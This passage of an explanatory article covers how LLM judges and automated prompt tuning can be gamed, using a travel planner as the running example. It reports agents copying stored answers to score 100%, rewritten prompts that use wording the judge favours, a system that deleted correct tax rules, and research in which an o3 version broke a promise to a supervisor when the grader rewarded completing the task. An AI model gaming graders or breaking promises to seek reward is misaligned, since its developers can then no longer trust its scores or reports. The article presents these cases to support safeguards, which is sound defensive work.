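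GPT-3.5 scored the original essays much as people did, but scored its own revisions far higher than people did. In the last round, people's ratings fell while GPT-3.5's scores stayed high. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving in both sets of ratings. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but by less, and people's ratings of its later versions rose.

The same GPT-3.5 judge gave scores close to human scores when it saw one essay at a time, without the loop's history. The inflation was clear when the writer and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and was no longer statistically significant when they saw different numbers. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the criteria in the same way. The experiment was small and the models are old, but the precaution is easy to implement. The travel planner can show the generator its earlier attempts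 and give the judge only the current plan and the grounding material.

Rule checks can also reward the wrong thing if they measure a substitute for the goal. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier study in which agents repeatedly rewrote code to improve an easily computed measure of its performance. In 73.8% of the attempts to optimise programs for graphics processors, and 46.8% of those on a set of algorithm problems, the measure improved but performance on the real task did not. A check that accepts a lift as proof that a trip suits someone who can't climb has this weakness, but a budget check that adds up the true prices doesn't, because the only way to pass it is to stay within the budget.

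### Rewriting prompts over many runs

Wahi, whose attempts to tune a judge's prompt brought little improvement, also ran systems in which one model rewrote another's instructions and kept whichever version scored best. Most of the systems reviewed contracts, and one assessed code. Over several months, Wahi recorded eleven kinds of evaluation failure and grouped them into four classes:

| Class | Example |
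|---|---|
| Judge bias | A program had a memory leak that would crash it under sustained use. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, and a human expert gave it 1. |
| Faults in the scoring code | A judge's prompt with no criteria scored better than the original. |
| Wrong reference labels | A data-loading error marked a contract without the required tax clauses as compliant. |
| Reward hacking | Agents copied stored answers and scored 100%. |

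The prompt with no criteria came from an early system for improving a judge of code quality. The model that rewrote the judge's prompt replaced the whole list of criteria with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose that the scoring code couldn't read, and the code silently entered a score of 3 out of 5 for every quality. The human average was closer to 3 than to the 4s and 5s the judge had been giving, so the average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92. The system adopted the new prompt, and the problem went undetected until a person noticed it. A separate "error" result would have prevented this failure, as it would have in the proof search that recorded errors as rejections.

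An agent had correctly reported the missing tax clauses, but the wrong label made its report look like a false alarm. The system then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions to remove the "error". This made the agent worse at checking every later contract, whereas in an ordinary test the label would have made only one score wrong.

The agents got the perfect score on a set of 47 contract cases by copying answers left over from earlier tests. Without access to those answers, the same system passed 68.1%. On six test sets, runs with access always scored 100%, while runs without it scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. A badly written case exposed the copying. Its reference answer treated an ordinary full stop as a serious contract violation, so the agents could not have passed it by honestly reviewing the contract.

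A system can also raise its score without access to any answers. In another of Wahi's systems, the rewritten prompt made the agent use wording that the judge favoured. The judge accepted 80.0% of explanations, up from 23.1%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

### Limiting the judge's authority

Wahi's remedy has two main rules. Rule checks outrank the judge, and no part of the system may both propose a change and apply it. A change to a prompt goes through these steps:

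1. A model without tools reads the failed cases and diagnoses the cause.
2. Another model without tools drafts a small change.
3. Ordinary code checks the draft. It limits the number of edits and new examples, rejects instructions to read files or run commands, and confirms that the output format is unchanged.
4. A reviewing model, the "Teacher", judges whether the change should also help on new cases.
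5. A coordinating agent applies the change if it passes both reviews, runs the tests again, and undoes the change if the pass rate falls.

If $S$ is the current prompt and $p$ the proposed change, the system keeps the change only when

$$M(p)=1,\quad T(p)=1\quad\text{and}\quad R(S+p)\ge R(S)$$

$M$ is the result of the code's checks, $T$ is the Teacher's verdict, and $R$ is the pass rate on the cases used for tuning. The Teacher cannot overrule a rejection by the code.

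The last condition is weaker than it looks because, in some of Wahi's test sets, a judge decides whether a case passes, so $R$ includes that judge's mistakes. The wording that raised the acceptance rate from 23.1% to 80.0% would easily satisfy $R(S+p)\ge R(S)$. Wahi also hides some cases from the models that diagnose, draft or review changes, which can reveal instructions that fit only the tuning cases. But wording the judge favours would probably raise the score on the hidden cases too, because the same judge grades them.

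Across about 50 rounds of changes, Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals. In six of them, the code and the Teacher accepted a change that lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%, and only rerunning the tests revealed the harm. Two other rejections occurred because the drafting model's instructions allowed three new examples while the code allowed one. The count also includes the empty prompt, although by Wahi's own account the system adopted it and a person caught it. The total therefore overstates how many bad changes the automatic checks stopped.

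The evidence that the improvements carry over to new cases is also thin. Wahi's strongest example is a set of 100 cases, with 81 used for tuning and 19 set aside. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the tuning cases and 10.5 on those set aside. But the second figure is a net gain of only two cases, and repeating the test with no changes could move the result by one case. Most of the other sets were too small to support any conclusion.

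The study has a single author, used one family of models, and measured each pass rate in a single run. The systems are internal to a company, so outsiders can't repeat the work. The Teacher is itself a language model, and it reviews text another model wrote to get its approval. The drafting model gets up to three attempts and has access to the Teacher's earlier objections, so a draft that passes on the third attempt may only be better adapted to the Teacher. Wahi acknowledges these limits. The examples show ways evaluation can fail, but not how often each failure happens.

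A team that automates changes to the travel planner's prompt can still use the two rules. The model that proposes changes should have no access to the budget check, the judge's criteria or the stored test requests. If it can edit them, it can raise the score without improving the plans.

### Training the generator on verdicts

A travel company could go further and train its generator to write plans that the judge approves. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, 200 were faulty and the judge flagged 140 of them. Suppose training removes exactly those 140 faults and changes nothing else. Only 60 faulty plans remain, which is an improvement, but the judge approves all of them. The same judge's detection rate has dropped from 70% to zero. More training on its verdicts can't remove the remaining faults, and could add more faults that the judge misses if they make a plan easier to approve.

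Training might also teach a model a more general habit of working out what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. The grader can be any automatic process that scores a model's work, including ordinary code. In one of their examples, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

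Such obvious cases are rare. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developer. The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on invented articles and papers in which the grader preferred one style of code and the developer preferred another. A second copy learned the reverse. For a style $f$, they measured

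$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f)-\text{rate}_f(\text{developer prefers } f)$$

In each case, the other party prefers the opposite style. A model that always uses the grader's preferred style has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always uses the developer's has a gap of −100, and one whose style doesn't depend on either preference has a gap of zero.

The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The invented documents claimed either that the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, or the reverse. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of runs in which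 the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended mostly on which behaviour it predicted would earn reward. The gap also tended to grow on coding style, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The versions tested had no safety training, so these figures don't describe the public version of o3.

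Two checks suggest the method measures what it is meant to. When the researchers trained models to favour the user, the grader or OpenAI's leaders, the largest gap on short programming tasks was always in favour of the party the model had been trained to favour. A version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests had a gap of 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the original. A similar version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which fits Redwood's view that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

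Reading a model's reasoning would not have caught every case. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 versions wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of runs but acted to please it in 39% to 42%.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and others, 2026) proposes a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Guessing what the grader wants can earn reward on every kind of task, while a trick specific to one kind earns reward only there. *Physics of RL* similarly finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

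*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested models in four kinds of task with flawed scoring, including one where the model evaluated itself. The models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

Even if a travel company never trains a model, the one it uses was probably trained by its developer with reinforcement learning, and it is unclear how much reward-seeking remains after safety training. As a precaution, the feedback report can describe what the traveller needs without mentioning what would raise the score. For example, it can include "the traveller cannot manage Friday's climb" instead of "the accessibility score is 4 out of 10", so that the generator has a reason to change the route rather than only a number to raise.

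### Signs and safeguards

The clearest sign of this problem is that the judge's scores keep rising while people's ratings stay flat or fall. A perfect score on a difficult test is also suspicious, as is a large gain from a change that affected only the wording. Fresh labels collected after each change to the generator may show that the judge's detection rate is falling. The text being evaluated can also manipulate the judge, which is another reason to let rule checks take precedence over the judge.

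No single safeguard catches all of these problems:

| Safeguard | Use in the travel planner | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen test cases | Keep some stored requests out of all tuning | Wording that impresses the judge on any request |
| A test no honest system can pass | Store a request whose "correct" answer names a hotel that doesn't exist | Cheating that doesn't involve copying answers |
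| Periodic human review | Have people rate plans from before and after a change, without knowing which are which | Rare faults, and any that are hard to see in the text |
| An independent outcome measure | Compare the price each traveller paid with the price in the plan, and count complaints | Faults that travellers never report |

The outcome measure is independent because it comes from the trip, not from anyone's reading of the plan. In Park and Choi's experiment with website changes, the simulated sign-ups were the independent measure. Real outcomes take longer to arrive, and they can change for reasons unrelated to the planner. For example, complaints might rise in August because the trams are crowded. The company should therefore run the old and new versions over the same weeks and divide similar requests between them at random.

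An outcome measure can also become a target. A system that rewrites its own prompt to minimise complaints might start turning away travellers with difficult requests. Using outcomes and human ratings to decide whether to keep a change is safer than giving them to the system as a score to maximise. Even this selects for changes that happen to do well on the unseen requests used for testing, so developers should replace those requests from time to time.
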